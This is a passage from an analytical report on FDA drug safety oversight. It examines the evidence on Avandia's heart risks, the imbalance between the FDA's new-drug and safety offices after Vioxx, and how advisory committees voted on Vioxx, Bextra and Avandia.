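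In June 2010, the same month as this update, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues published a cohort study of 227,571 Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had started Avandia or pioglitazone between 2006 and 2009. Patients on Avandia had 27% more strokes, 25% more heart failure and 14% more deaths than those on pioglitazone, all statistically significant differences. Heart attacks, the subject of the dispute, were only 6% more common, which was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.18).

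The cohort was large enough to make it very unlikely that heart attacks among patients who reached a hospital were 43% more common than with pioglitazone. Some of the extra deaths may have been from heart attacks that killed patients before they got there. Confounding could also have contributed to the extra deaths, since this was not a randomised trial.

The choice of comparison drug also matters, because pioglitazone may protect patients. In an earlier meta-analysis of pioglitazone trials, patients on the drug had 18% fewer deaths, heart attacks and strokes (hazard ratio 0.82). If that effect is real, a harmless Avandia would look about 22% worse beside pioglitazone, just as Vioxx looked worse beside naproxen. Graham's study therefore could not show that Avandia damaged the heart, but it was still good evidence for preferring pioglitazone, since the reason for the difference hardly matters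 to a patient choosing between the two drugs.

### The second review of RECORD

After its advisers met in July 2010, the FDA required GlaxoSmithKline to commission a new review of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD. The company paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group, to do it. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team searched the trial's database with a computer program and read the case reports. The original committee had considered only deaths and hospital stays, but the Duke reviewers considered anything that might have been a heart attack or stroke. They ruled on 314 deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes without knowing who had taken Avandia.

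| Outcome | Original: Avandia / comparison | Original hazard ratio | Duke: Avandia / comparison | Duke hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from a cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 / 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 / 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

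Marciniak had estimated that about 15 more heart attacks on Avandia would make the increase statistically significant. The Duke review added four on Avandia and four on the comparison drugs. This even split largely refutes the charge that the original committee's handling of reported events had hidden a danger. The results were similar when the Duke team counted only events before June 2007, when publicity about Nissen's analysis could have changed what doctors reported.

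The reviewers could not fix the flaws in the trial's design. They obtained only 328 extra person-years of follow-up, compared with more than 25,000 in total, because many research groups had disbanded and some countries did not allow access to records. Follow-up for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was incomplete for about 17% of patients. The reviewers could not establish a cause for 120 of the 314 deaths, and some of those 120 may have been heart attacks. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that they could not know how many events the trial's doctors had failed to report.

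Deaths from any cause are the most reassuring part of the evidence. Counting them requires no judgement about diagnosis, the team knew whether 96% of patients were alive, and fewer patients died on Avandia. The difference was not statistically significant, but a drug that caused many fatal heart attacks should have led to more deaths.

NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) reported that most of the agency's reviewers strongly supported the Duke findings. Marciniak, the exception, objected that the review was not truly independent and had collected little new information, according to MDedge.

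In November 2013 the FDA removed its limits on prescribing and dispensing Avandia. It said that the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). This wording is accurate, but RECORD had not ruled out the signal either, because the Duke confidence interval for heart attacks still allowed an increase of up to 59%.

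Another analysis from 2013, of 2,368 patients with diabetes and coronary artery disease in the BARI 2D trial, also favoured the drug. NEJM (2013) reported that over 4.5 years, those who took Avandia had about as many heart attacks as those who took neither Avandia nor a related drug, and fewer strokes. But doctors chose who received Avandia instead of assigning it at random, and they may have avoided giving it to patients with the weakest hearts.

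### Patient records in 2020

More than a decade after Nissen and Wolski asked for such an analysis, outside researchers combined the records of individual patients from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. GlaxoSmithKline had made the records available, and Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the analysis in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*. The team included Joseph Ross and Harlan Krumholz, who had also worked on the Vioxx data.

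In 26 of the 29 trials that earlier meta-analyses had also covered, the records contained more heart attacks than GlaxoSmithKline's summaries. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when the team added trials for which it had only summary data. The odds ratio for heart attacks, heart failure and all deaths combined was statistically significant, at 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). However, of these outcomes, only heart failure was significant by itself, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and nobody disputed that Avandia could cause it.

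Even this analysis undercounted deaths in four trials, as the team found after Marciniak challenged its published event counts. The journal's 2021 correction to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* gives differences of 28, 24 and 11 fatal events for three of them. The fourth was ADOPT. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) explained in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* that they could not rerun the analysis because their access had expired and GlaxoSmithKline had moved the data to another platform. They believed that their overall conclusions still held. The undercount affects the results for deaths and for the combined outcome much more than the result for heart attacks.

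| Analysis | Avandia compared with | Heart attacks, ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007, 42 trials | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| RECORD, 2009 | Metformin and a sulfonylurea | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010, 56 trials | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) |
| Graham's cohort, 2010 | Pioglitazone | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) |
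| RECORD, reviewed by Mahaffey and colleagues, 2013 | Metformin and a sulfonylurea | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020, patient records only | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020, with summary data added | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |

The rows are not seven independent studies, since several of them use the same trials. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

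### A real risk or a false alarm

Several findings support the view that regulators resisted a real risk for too long. Every estimate in the table is above 1, and GlaxoSmithKline's own meta-analyses had found an increase in risk of about 30% before Nissen and Wolski published theirs. The drug could also plausibly cause harm in two ways. According to its label, Avandia raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by an average of 18.6% at the higher dose, and the fluid retention it causes can strain a weak heart. RECORD, the main evidence for safety, had a design that could easily miss heart attacks.

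On this view, the company should have had to show that Avandia was safe. Singh and Loke argued that a diabetes drug should at least not harm the heart, because two thirds of people with diabetes die of cardiovascular disease. Nobody had shown that Avandia prevented heart attacks or prolonged life, and pioglitazone was available, so doctors did not need proof that Avandia was harmful to prefer pioglitazone.

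The first reason to suspect a false alarm is that the 2007 result was weak. It depended on about 13 extra heart attacks in trials that mostly had no independent check on diagnoses. Striking first results also often overstate an effect, because researchers and journals give less attention to unremarkable ones. The estimate for heart attacks shrank as the data improved, from 1.43 to 1.28 and then to 1.17 or less, and the apparent excess of cardiovascular deaths shrank even faster. The RECORD trial followed patients for years and found fewer deaths on Avandia, and a second team that reviewed its records reached the same result.

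Overall, the evidence suggests a small increase in heart attacks, perhaps 10% to 30%, but no increase is still plausible. Among patients with the 2% yearly risk that von Eschenbach used as his example, a 15% increase would mean three extra heart attacks a year for every thousand treated. That would be a serious harm for a drug with millions of users, and very hard to detect. An increase as large as 43% now looks unlikely, but the extra risk of heart failure is well established.

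A large double-blind trial could have settled the dispute, and one called TIDE was under way when the FDA put it on hold in 2010 because of the same safety concerns. Friedrich and colleagues had predicted in 2009 that doctors might stop prescribing Avandia before there was a definite answer, and thought this would not be unreasonable.

### Checking a disputed meta-analysis

It helps to begin with the number of events, since a meta-analysis of 28,000 patients can still contain very little information. For two groups of equal size, the number of events needed for 80% power is roughly

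$$d=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

where HR is the hazard ratio to be detected. A 43% increase takes about 245 heart attacks, and a 15% increase about 1,600. Nissen and Wolski had 158 in 2007, and RECORD originally counted 120. A reader who does this calculation first will not expect either source to settle the question, whatever its p-value.

The next step is to check whether the result holds under reasonable changes, such as moving two events from one group to the other, using another method for rare events, or leaving out the largest trial. If only the p-value changes, the dispute is mostly about the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. If the estimate changes a lot, as it did for cardiovascular deaths when RECORD was added, the data are too sparse to support a firm conclusion.

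Differences in how long patients stayed in each group can also distort the combined results. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a set of 54 Avandia trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In 66% of them, a larger share of patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the Avandia group. If a trial stops recording events when patients leave, those who stay longer have more time to have a recorded heart attack, so simple counts would make Avandia look more dangerous than it was. Nissen and Wolski had assumed that follow-up was similar in both groups, and without the dates of the heart attacks they could not correct for any difference.

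Finally, analysts need to check the counts against more than one source. One GlaxoSmithKline summary of ADOPT listed 48 deaths, while the full report listed 96, because the summary covered only deaths during treatment and the following 30 days. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross recommend comparing such counts with journal papers and trial registries, and keeping the original data and code available for about five years after publication. Without the data and code, even the original analysts may be unable to explain their errors.

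## Weighing the evidence inside the FDA

In 2004, the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided whether the combined trial results justified action against them. A smaller Office of Drug Safety studied harms after approval but could only advise, so reviewers there who wanted a drug withdrawn had to persuade colleagues who had already judged it safe enough to sell.

### Two unequal offices

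The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared the two offices in *Drug Safety* (2006). Its figures are for fiscal year 2005.

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Share of spending from company fees | 52% | 28% |
| Role once a drug is on sale | Decides | Advises |

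A 1992 law introduced the fees, which drug companies pay to help fund the review of their applications. In return, the FDA tries to decide on those applications by set deadlines. The safety office's work on drugs already on sale had no such deadlines.

The staff numbers make the imbalance look somewhat larger than it was, because the FDA estimated that the Office of New Drugs spent 51% of its time on safety, before or after approval. But that office also largely chose what the safety staff worked on, by requesting written analyses, called consults, when it had questions about a drug. The 47 people who monitored marketed drugs completed about 600 consults in fiscal year 2004. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71% of them, and the safety staff had initiated only 7% themselves.

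The offices also trusted different evidence. The physicians who ran the Office of New Drugs relied heavily on clinical trials and considered which treatments would remain for patients with a given disease. The pharmacists and epidemiologists in the safety office worked mainly from adverse event reports and patient records. The two offices could therefore disagree about a drug even when no one was defending an earlier decision.

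### Graham's testimony and the FDA's answer

David Graham, who later led the Medicare study of Avandia, was an associate director of the safety office when Merck withdrew Vioxx. Seven weeks later, he testified to the Senate Finance Committee that it was "an inherent conflict of interest" for the group that approved a drug to also decide what to do about its harms (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

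Graham's main example was his own research. After the VIGOR trial he had spent nearly three years on a study of Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California. Patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden death compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival painkiller, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. In August 2004 he prepared a conference poster in which he concluded that nobody should take the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the work. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. A manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

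Sandra Kweder spoke for the FDA at the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). She confirmed that the Office of New Drugs made the final decisions but denied that it kept the safety office from doing its work. She said that a safety reviewer had worked on Vioxx with the new-drug staff every day and that disagreement was a normal part of science. She also disputed how much the Kaiser study added. It supported VIGOR's finding about the high dose, but at the lower dose the risk looked similar to that of two older painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac.

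Kweder conceded that the label change had taken much longer than usual. It came 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results, whereas such changes normally took several months at most. She explained that Merck was still collecting data during that time.

California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* relays a Washington Post report that FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower group to discredit Graham, which is hard to describe as ordinary scientific debate. But a conflict of interest in the Office of New Drugs cannot fully explain the resistance, because managers in the safety office, who had not approved Vioxx, opposed him too. Graham thought they wanted to please the larger office, but they may also have had honest doubts about the study. According to the GAO, safety office staff had concluded in 2001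 that their patient data could not establish that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

Graham also objected to the standard of proof. He argued that the FDA usually approves a drug only if there is at least 95% certainty that it works, and then treats it as safe until someone shows with 95% certainty that it is not. He compared this to a gun with 100 chambers that the agency would call unloaded if it held only 90 bullets. The comparison is misleading because a statistically significant result does not mean a 95% probability that the drug is dangerous. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, since uncertainty counts against the company before approval but against anyone who wants the drug removed afterwards. Still, the FDA did not always wait for statistical significance, as its Avandia warning of April 2006 shows.

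### Disputes over Bextra, Arava and antidepressants

The GAO studied several disputes between the offices, including one about Bextra, a painkiller similar to Vioxx. In March 2004 the safety staff estimated that Bextra's risk of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs, and they recommended a boxed warning. The new-drug division disagreed and asked for another comparison. It accepted the warning about five months later, and in 2005 the FDA asked the company to withdraw Bextra, partly because of the skin reactions.

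The dispute over Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, is less clear-cut. In 2002 two safety reviewers, one of them Graham, concluded that it caused too much liver failure to stay on the market. Their division director agreed, but the head of the safety office did not. A panel of senior staff from both offices then examined 16 cases of liver failure, and most members thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. Outside liver specialists found some possible cases but no definite ones.

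In March 2003 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether Arava's benefits outweighed its risks. The Office of New Drugs presented its own analysis but did not let the safety staff present theirs, which it considered scientifically unsound. The advisers voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the drug stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The safety reviewers may well have been wrong about Arava, but the vote is weak evidence that they were, because the advisers had not heard their case.

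Something similar happened in February 2004. A safety reviewer had found a link between antidepressants and suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children, but the Office of New Drugs thought his analysis was too preliminary to present in detail to the advisers. It wanted outside experts to reclassify the events first, because companies might have classified them inconsistently. The reviewer agreed this would be useful but pointed out that it would take months, and he proposed discouraging the use of all but one of the drugs for children with depression in the meantime. The heads of the drug center and the Office of New Drugs later told the GAO that keeping him from presenting had been a mistake.

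The FDA objected that such exclusions were rare and that the two offices usually cooperated. Staff in both offices told the GAO the same, so this is probably true. But the agency could not easily have shown how well the system worked. It had no agreed criteria for when a risk called for a warning or a withdrawal, so the outcome depended on the judgment of whoever handled the case. The safety office kept a database of its consults but did not record what its staff had recommended or what happened next, and some staff said their consults disappeared into a "black hole". When the GAO asked for a summary of the office's 2004 recommendations, it could not provide one.

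### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review the whole system. Graham told the Senate not to expect anything meaningful from the review, since earlier ones had changed little. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), the Institute's report, first came out in September 2006 and raised several of the same concerns as Graham. It found a serious shortage of resources, unclear and insufficient legal powers, and an organisational culture in the drug center that was "not optimally functional". It also said that the fee programme put too much emphasis on fast approvals and not enough on safety.

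The committee wanted a member of the safety office on the team reviewing each new drug application. After approval, the two offices would share authority over any safety-related action. Congress would add safety goals to the fee programme, and the FDA commissioner would serve a six-year term and could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Joint authority was a compromise that would have ended the safety office's purely advisory role but kept both offices inside the drug center. The committee did not examine in depth how the FDA had handled particular drugs, and it took no position on whether there was a drug safety crisis. Its report is therefore good evidence that the FDA's organisation had weaknesses, but it cannot show how much sooner a better-organised FDA would have acted on Vioxx.

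### What changed after 2006

The safety office became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology in 2006. The FDA also planned to remove a layer of management above it so that its director would report directly to the head of the drug center. This would give the office the same rank as the Office of New Drugs, but not the same authority to make decisions.

The FDA replied to the Institute's report in 2007 with a document of the same title, *The Future of Drug Safety*, in which it said it was in "substantial agreement" with most of the recommendations. It proposed using company fees to hire more drug safety experts and to cover a drug's whole life on the market, but acknowledged that this would provide much less money than the Institute's full programme needed. According to Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report*, the plan was in several respects not quite what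 the Institute had in mind. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers and required it to report on how its review and safety offices worked together.

The FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board in spring 2005 to advise the head of the drug center on important safety problems and settle disputes between offices. It had 11 voting members from the center, including three from each of the two offices, as well as representatives of other federal agencies. Members could not vote on drugs they had reviewed. The board met in private and published short summaries. The GAO pointed out a weakness: the board made its recommendations to the head of the center, who was also in charge of approvals. A separate procedure for individual scientists who disagreed with a decision had the same flaw. By February 2006 nobody had used either the board or the procedure to resolve a dispute.

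The GAO had asked the FDA to track the safety staff's recommendations, finish a long-delayed policy on major safety decisions, make its dispute procedure more independent, and clarify when safety staff could address the outside advisers. In March 2007 the GAO told Congress that the agency's plans could satisfy three of the four requests, but that the FDA had not fully carried out any of them.

The GAO's November 2009 follow-up found partial progress. According to PharmTech's *GAO Recommends FDA Continue Its Work on Postmarket Safety Issues*, the FDA had moved some review duties to the safety office and planned to give it responsibility for certain drug safety studies. But the dispute procedure was no more independent than before, and staff in both offices had too much work to meet all their responsibilities. The new duties give the safety office more influence only if it has enough staff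 to carry them out, and they don't give it an equal say in whether a drug stays on sale.

Outsiders can now follow safety issues more easily. For example, the FDA included the eye disease linked to GLP-1 drugs on a public list of potential signals while it was still deciding what to do. The list gives the agency's position, but not what its safety reviewers recommended or whether anyone overruled them.

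### A separate safety agency

The Center for Effective Government's *Critics Diagnose Systemic Maladies of FDA* (2004) reported that, less than two weeks after Graham's testimony, advocates were calling for an independent agency to review drug safety. Graham recalled that an expert panel had recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory powers in the late 1970s, but that nobody had carried it out. At the hearing, Senator Max Baucus argued for separation on the grounds that people who have approved a drug will tend to hear a warning about it as criticism of their own decision. Kweder said she had no objection to an independent safety office and thought the idea deserved careful study.

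A separate agency could start its own investigations, publish its conclusions and act without the consent of the people who approved the drug. Graham pointed to Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could cause liver failure. It was sold in Britain until December 1997 but in the United States until March 2000, while the FDA tried to manage the risk in other ways. The delay was serious, but the dates alone do not show that the division of work between the offices caused it.

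The main argument for keeping drug approval and safety monitoring in the same agency is that nobody can decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how the drug helps patients and what else they could take. The Institute of Medicine's committee held that risk and benefit "cannot be considered in isolation". The doctors in the Office of New Drugs already know the diseases and the alternative treatments, and a separate agency would have to build the same expertise. It could also develop its own bias, toward withdrawing drugs, because the public would blame it for deaths from a drug it had left on sale but seldom for the suffering of patients who lost a useful one.

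A new, independent agency would still have had to get the Vioxx data from Merck. If it had sided with its reviewers on Arava, patients would have lost a drug that the outside specialists did not clearly blame for any of the cases.

Joint authority therefore looks like the better remedy. The safety office could have used its own vote to force an earlier decision on Bextra's skin reactions, while arthritis specialists could still have made the case for Arava. But if the offices disagree and the head of the drug center breaks the tie, the person responsible for approvals still makes the final decision. Publishing both offices' written opinions would at least let outsiders judge whether that decision was reasonable.

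### Leadership and capacity in 2026

An office without stable leadership can make only limited use of its formal powers. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors, four of them acting, in the ten years before the GAO's 2006 report. The office had no permanent director during Vioxx's last year on the market. The head of the drug center told the GAO that the turnover had hurt the staff's work and morale. One employee said that safety problems often take a long time to resolve, so it helps if the director remembers how they began.

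The FDA had only an acting commissioner when Graham testified, and in late 2026 it was again waiting for its next leader. Gardner (2026) reported in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* on 18 November that Heidi Overton had lost crucial support in the Senate over vaccines, access to abortion drugs and flavoured vapes. The six-year term that the Institute of Medicine proposed would not have prevented this, because it would protect commissioners from dismissal only once the Senate has confirmed them.

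Analysts did not expect the failed nomination to disrupt the agency. That is plausible for drug safety, since the drug center handles most decisions from start to finish. Nine days earlier, the FDA had required the eye warning on GLP-1 drugs, but one warning is not enough to tell whether the center has enough staff. The center's capacity depends more on how many experienced safety reviewers it has, and how long their managers stay, than on who is commissioner.

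## Putting the question to an advisory committee

When its offices disagree about a drug, the FDA can put the question to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public. Committees discussed Vioxx in 2001 and 2005 and Avandia in 2007 and 2010. No majority favoured withdrawal at any of these meetings, though in 2010 more members chose it than any other option.

### How a committee works

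The FDA decides whether to call a committee, who sits on it and what to ask. It has standing committees for different fields of medicine. For the painkillers in 2005 and for Avandia, it combined the committee that covered the disease with one on drug safety and risk management. It can also invite extra experts for a single meeting, and some of them vote. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a study of these meetings, also mentions guest speakers, members of the public who testify at an open hearing, and industry representatives who can't vote.

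Many leading specialists have worked for drug companies, so the FDA checks advisers' financial interests before meetings. Federal law allows an adviser with a conflict to take part if the appointing official certifies that the need for the adviser's services outweighs the conflict. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, counts seven experts with declared interests at the 2001 meeting on Vioxx, five of whom received full waivers. The FDA gave details for only one of the seven, Byron Cryer, who had received a research grant and speaking fees from Merck.

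Committee members receive background documents from the FDA and the company. For the 2010 meeting on Avandia, they received about 1,000 pages and heard 18 presentations with some 500 slides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA panel says Avandia should stay, but with restrictions* (2010). The FDA then asks the committee written questions, generally including at least one for a vote. The agency regularly follows the committee's advice but is not legally required to, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

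### Vioxx in February 2001

The advisory committee met on 8 February 2001 to discuss Vioxx's label. Citing the VIGOR trial, Merck wanted to remove the warning about stomach damage and add rheumatoid arthritis to the approved uses. The FDA asked the committee how the label should describe the risks to the stomach and heart, what to tell doctors about adding low-dose aspirin, how to balance the benefit against the risk, and whether more studies were needed. It did not ask whether Vioxx should stay on sale.

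The members had data showing that patients on Vioxx had 2.37 times the risk of a cardiovascular event compared with patients on naproxen (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06). An FDA cardiologist, Shari Targum, had pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial supported the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Steven Nissen, who sat on this committee six years before he published his analysis of Avandia, thought that naproxen explained at least part of the difference and wanted the label to avoid overstating the risk. The rheumatologist David Wofsy said that "further studies are always warranted", and according to Berman the committee did not press the FDA to require any.

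The committee recommended that the label mention both the lower risk to the stomach and the risk to the heart. In PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*, Woodcock later summed up the conclusion about VIGOR as "we didn't know what was the cause". The new label came 14 months after the meeting.

Six months after the meeting, Nissen and two colleagues published a paper in which they called a trial of the heart risk "mandatory". Berman argues that the committee could have said the same in February and spared the public three and a half years of marketing. That is too optimistic, because a new trial would have taken years. Even APPROVe, which was already under way, produced no answer until September 2004.

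A pooled analysis of Merck's existing trials would have been much faster, and the Berne and Bristol team later calculated that it would already have shown a significant excess of heart attacks. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, quotes a comment made at the meeting that VIGOR and a similar trial of Celebrex offered "a wealth of opportunity" for meta-analysis.

### Three painkillers in February 2005

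Before the FDA's next meeting, on 16–18 February 2005, Merck had withdrawn Vioxx and trials had raised similar concerns about Celebrex and Bextra. The 32 voting members agreed that all three drugs increased the risk of heart problems. They then voted on whether each drug should be on the market. For Celebrex (celecoxib), the question was "Does the overall risk versus benefit profile of celecoxib support marketing in the US?"

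| Drug | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Vioxx | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Bextra | 17 | 13 | 2 |

The members who voted yes wanted different things. MDedge reported that the panel advised dropping the highest dose of Vioxx and limiting patients to the lowest one. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, an FDA memo by Jenkins and Seligman dated 6 April 2005, described the members' opinions on the conditions for its return as "often contradictory". Much of the press called the vote a victory for Vioxx, but Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, stressed its "very narrow margin", according to HCPLive's *COX-2 Inhibitors*. The memo recommended consulting another committee if Merck tried to bring the drug back.

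The FDA sought to withdraw Bextra against the majority's advice. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, since no data showed that Bextra was worse than similar painkillers. But its skin reactions were unpredictable, and the FDA had received seven reports of deaths from them. The drug had no proven advantage, and patients could choose from more than 20 alternatives. They also claimed in the memo that the committee's votes supported withdrawal "at least in part". This was a generous interpretation, since the committee had voted 17 to 13 in favour of the drug, but several of the 13 had given much the same reasons as the FDA.

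One member, Arthur Levin, said he voted no on one of the drugs partly because any new safeguards would take months to appear. Healio's *Merck stands by rofecoxib recall action* (2012) reports that he also doubted the FDA could limit the drug to suitable patients. For Bextra, at least, FDA officials recommended action within seven weeks.

### Members with industry ties

A week after the 2005 meeting, the New York Times published an analysis of the members' links to industry. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, had searched medical journals and other public records, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*. Ten of the 32 members had worked for Merck, Pfizer (the maker of Celebrex and Bextra) or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. CBS News reported how they voted.

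| Members | Vioxx, yes–no | Bextra, yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with ties | 9–1 | 9–1 |
| 22 without known ties | 8–14 | 8–12, with 2 abstentions |
| All 32 | 17–15 | 17–13, with 2 abstentions |

Without the ten members' votes, both drugs would have lost. Celebrex would still have won, because only one member opposed it. The same newspaper analysis concerned the 2005 vote, but Berman cites it as evidence about the 2001 committee.

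The difference is unlikely to be chance. If ties had nothing to do with the votes on Vioxx, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007, Fisher's exact test). But this does not show that money changed anyone's mind. MDedge reported that rheumatologists had tipped the balance towards keeping Vioxx and Bextra. They treat the patients who need these drugs, which could explain their votes, and they are probably also the doctors whom makers of arthritis drugs most often hire. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the votes of rheumatologists with and without ties.

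The analysis also grouped the three companies together, so a consultant for Merck counted as having a tie when voting on Pfizer's Bextra. Excluding all ten members would have removed a possible bias but might also have removed some of the doctors who knew most about arthritis.

### Avandia in July 2007

The FDA had planned an advisory committee meeting on Avandia for November 2007 but moved it up to 30 July because three meta-analyses had become available, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2007). The safety office recommended withdrawal, while the Office of New Drugs thought the data were insufficient. The committee heard the safety office's case, unlike in the dispute over Arava.

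The members voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased the risk of cardiac ischaemia, meaning poor blood flow to the heart. They then voted 22 to 1 to keep it on the market, as FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Committees Recommend Keeping Avandia on Market* reported. So at least 19 of the 23 agreed that the drug increased the risk and still voted to keep it. The two votes are compatible because the first did not settle how large the risk was or whether the benefits outweighed it. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Should Stay On Market, Committee Says* (2007) attributes the second vote to weak safety data and medical need.

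The committee did not vote on what else the FDA should do, though most members suggested stronger warnings. In November the agency added the possible risk of heart attacks to Avandia's boxed warning and required a trial, TIDE, comparing Avandia with pioglitazone. TIDE did not begin enrolling patients until May 2009, almost two years after the meeting.

### Avandia in July 2010

In October 2009 the director of the safety office again recommended removing Avandia, in a memo quoted by Science-Based Medicine. In December Woodcock, by then head of the drug center, told both offices to review the new data and prepare for another committee meeting. When the meeting opened on 13 July 2010, the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told the members that the agency's scientists disagreed and that the committee should hear each side directly. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Advisory Committee Re-Review Reflects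 Well On FDA* (2010) describes two FDA heart specialists arguing in public over whether the RECORD trial had cleared the drug.

Scientific American's *Diabetes drug investigation yields unclear decision from FDA committee* reports that 21 of the 33 members agreed that Avandia increased the risk of heart attack compared with other diabetes drugs. The panel found too little evidence that the drug increased deaths. This time the FDA offered five options instead of a yes-or-no question on marketing. I.M. Matters' *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010) gives the votes for four of the options, and the fifth received none. American Medical News (2010) also reports one abstention.

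| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Withdraw Avandia | 12 |
| Keep it, with restrictions and stronger warnings | 10 |
| Keep it, with stronger warnings only | 7 |
| Keep it, with no changes | 3 |
| Abstained | 1 |

These votes support several different headlines, depending on how they are grouped.

| Grouping | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Each option separately | 12, 10, 7, 3 | Withdrawal is the most popular choice |
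| Keep in any form, or withdraw | 20–12 | Panel votes to keep Avandia |
| Withdraw or restrict, or do neither | 22–10 | Panel wants Avandia withdrawn or restricted |
| Any new measure, or no changes | 29–3 | Panel overwhelmingly wants tougher action |
| Withdraw, restrict, or do neither | 12, 10, 10 | Panel splits three ways |

GlaxoSmithKline chose the second grouping and announced, in *GlaxoSmithKline statement in response to FDA Advisory Committees’ vote on safety*, that the committee had voted to let Avandia stay on the market. Harris's *F.D.A. Panel Votes to Restrict Avandia* (2010), in the New York Times, used the third, and BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) used the last. Nissen said the panel had given the FDA's leaders "enough ammunition to withdraw the drug" if they wanted to.

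Restriction has the best claim to be the committee's overall choice, even though it came second. If members whose first choice was unavailable had picked the nearest remaining option, restriction would have beaten withdrawal by 20 to 12 in a direct vote, with the support of everyone who wanted milder action. It would also have beaten stronger warnings alone by 22 to 10, with the support of those who wanted withdrawal, and no changes by at least as wide a margin.

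The assumption may not hold for every member. One who doubted that the FDA could enforce a restriction, as Levin had in 2005, might have ranked restriction last. But the FDA, too, chose restriction that September.

If the FDA had asked the 2005 question again, the vote would probably have been 20 to 12 in favour of marketing, and the count would not have shown that half of the 20 wanted restrictions. Offering five options gave the agency much more useful advice, even if it produced a less decisive headline.

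Support for withdrawal rose from one of 23 members in 2007 to 12 of 33 in 2010. New members do not fully explain the increase, since many who served both times took a harsher view in 2010, according to Pink Sheet's *Revenge Of The "Brain-Dead Kangaroos"*. The mix of specialists may still have mattered. In the Endocrine Society's *Joint Statement for Health Care Providers* (2010), three medical societies observed that experts in statistics and epidemiology dominated the panel.

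The committee also recommended continuing TIDE, but a week after the vote the FDA stopped the trial from enrolling new patients.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

Research on this question mostly concerns approvals. A study led by Daval, reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask*, found 86% agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions on new and supplemental approvals a year later. The FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote and approved the rest. With Bextra, however, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

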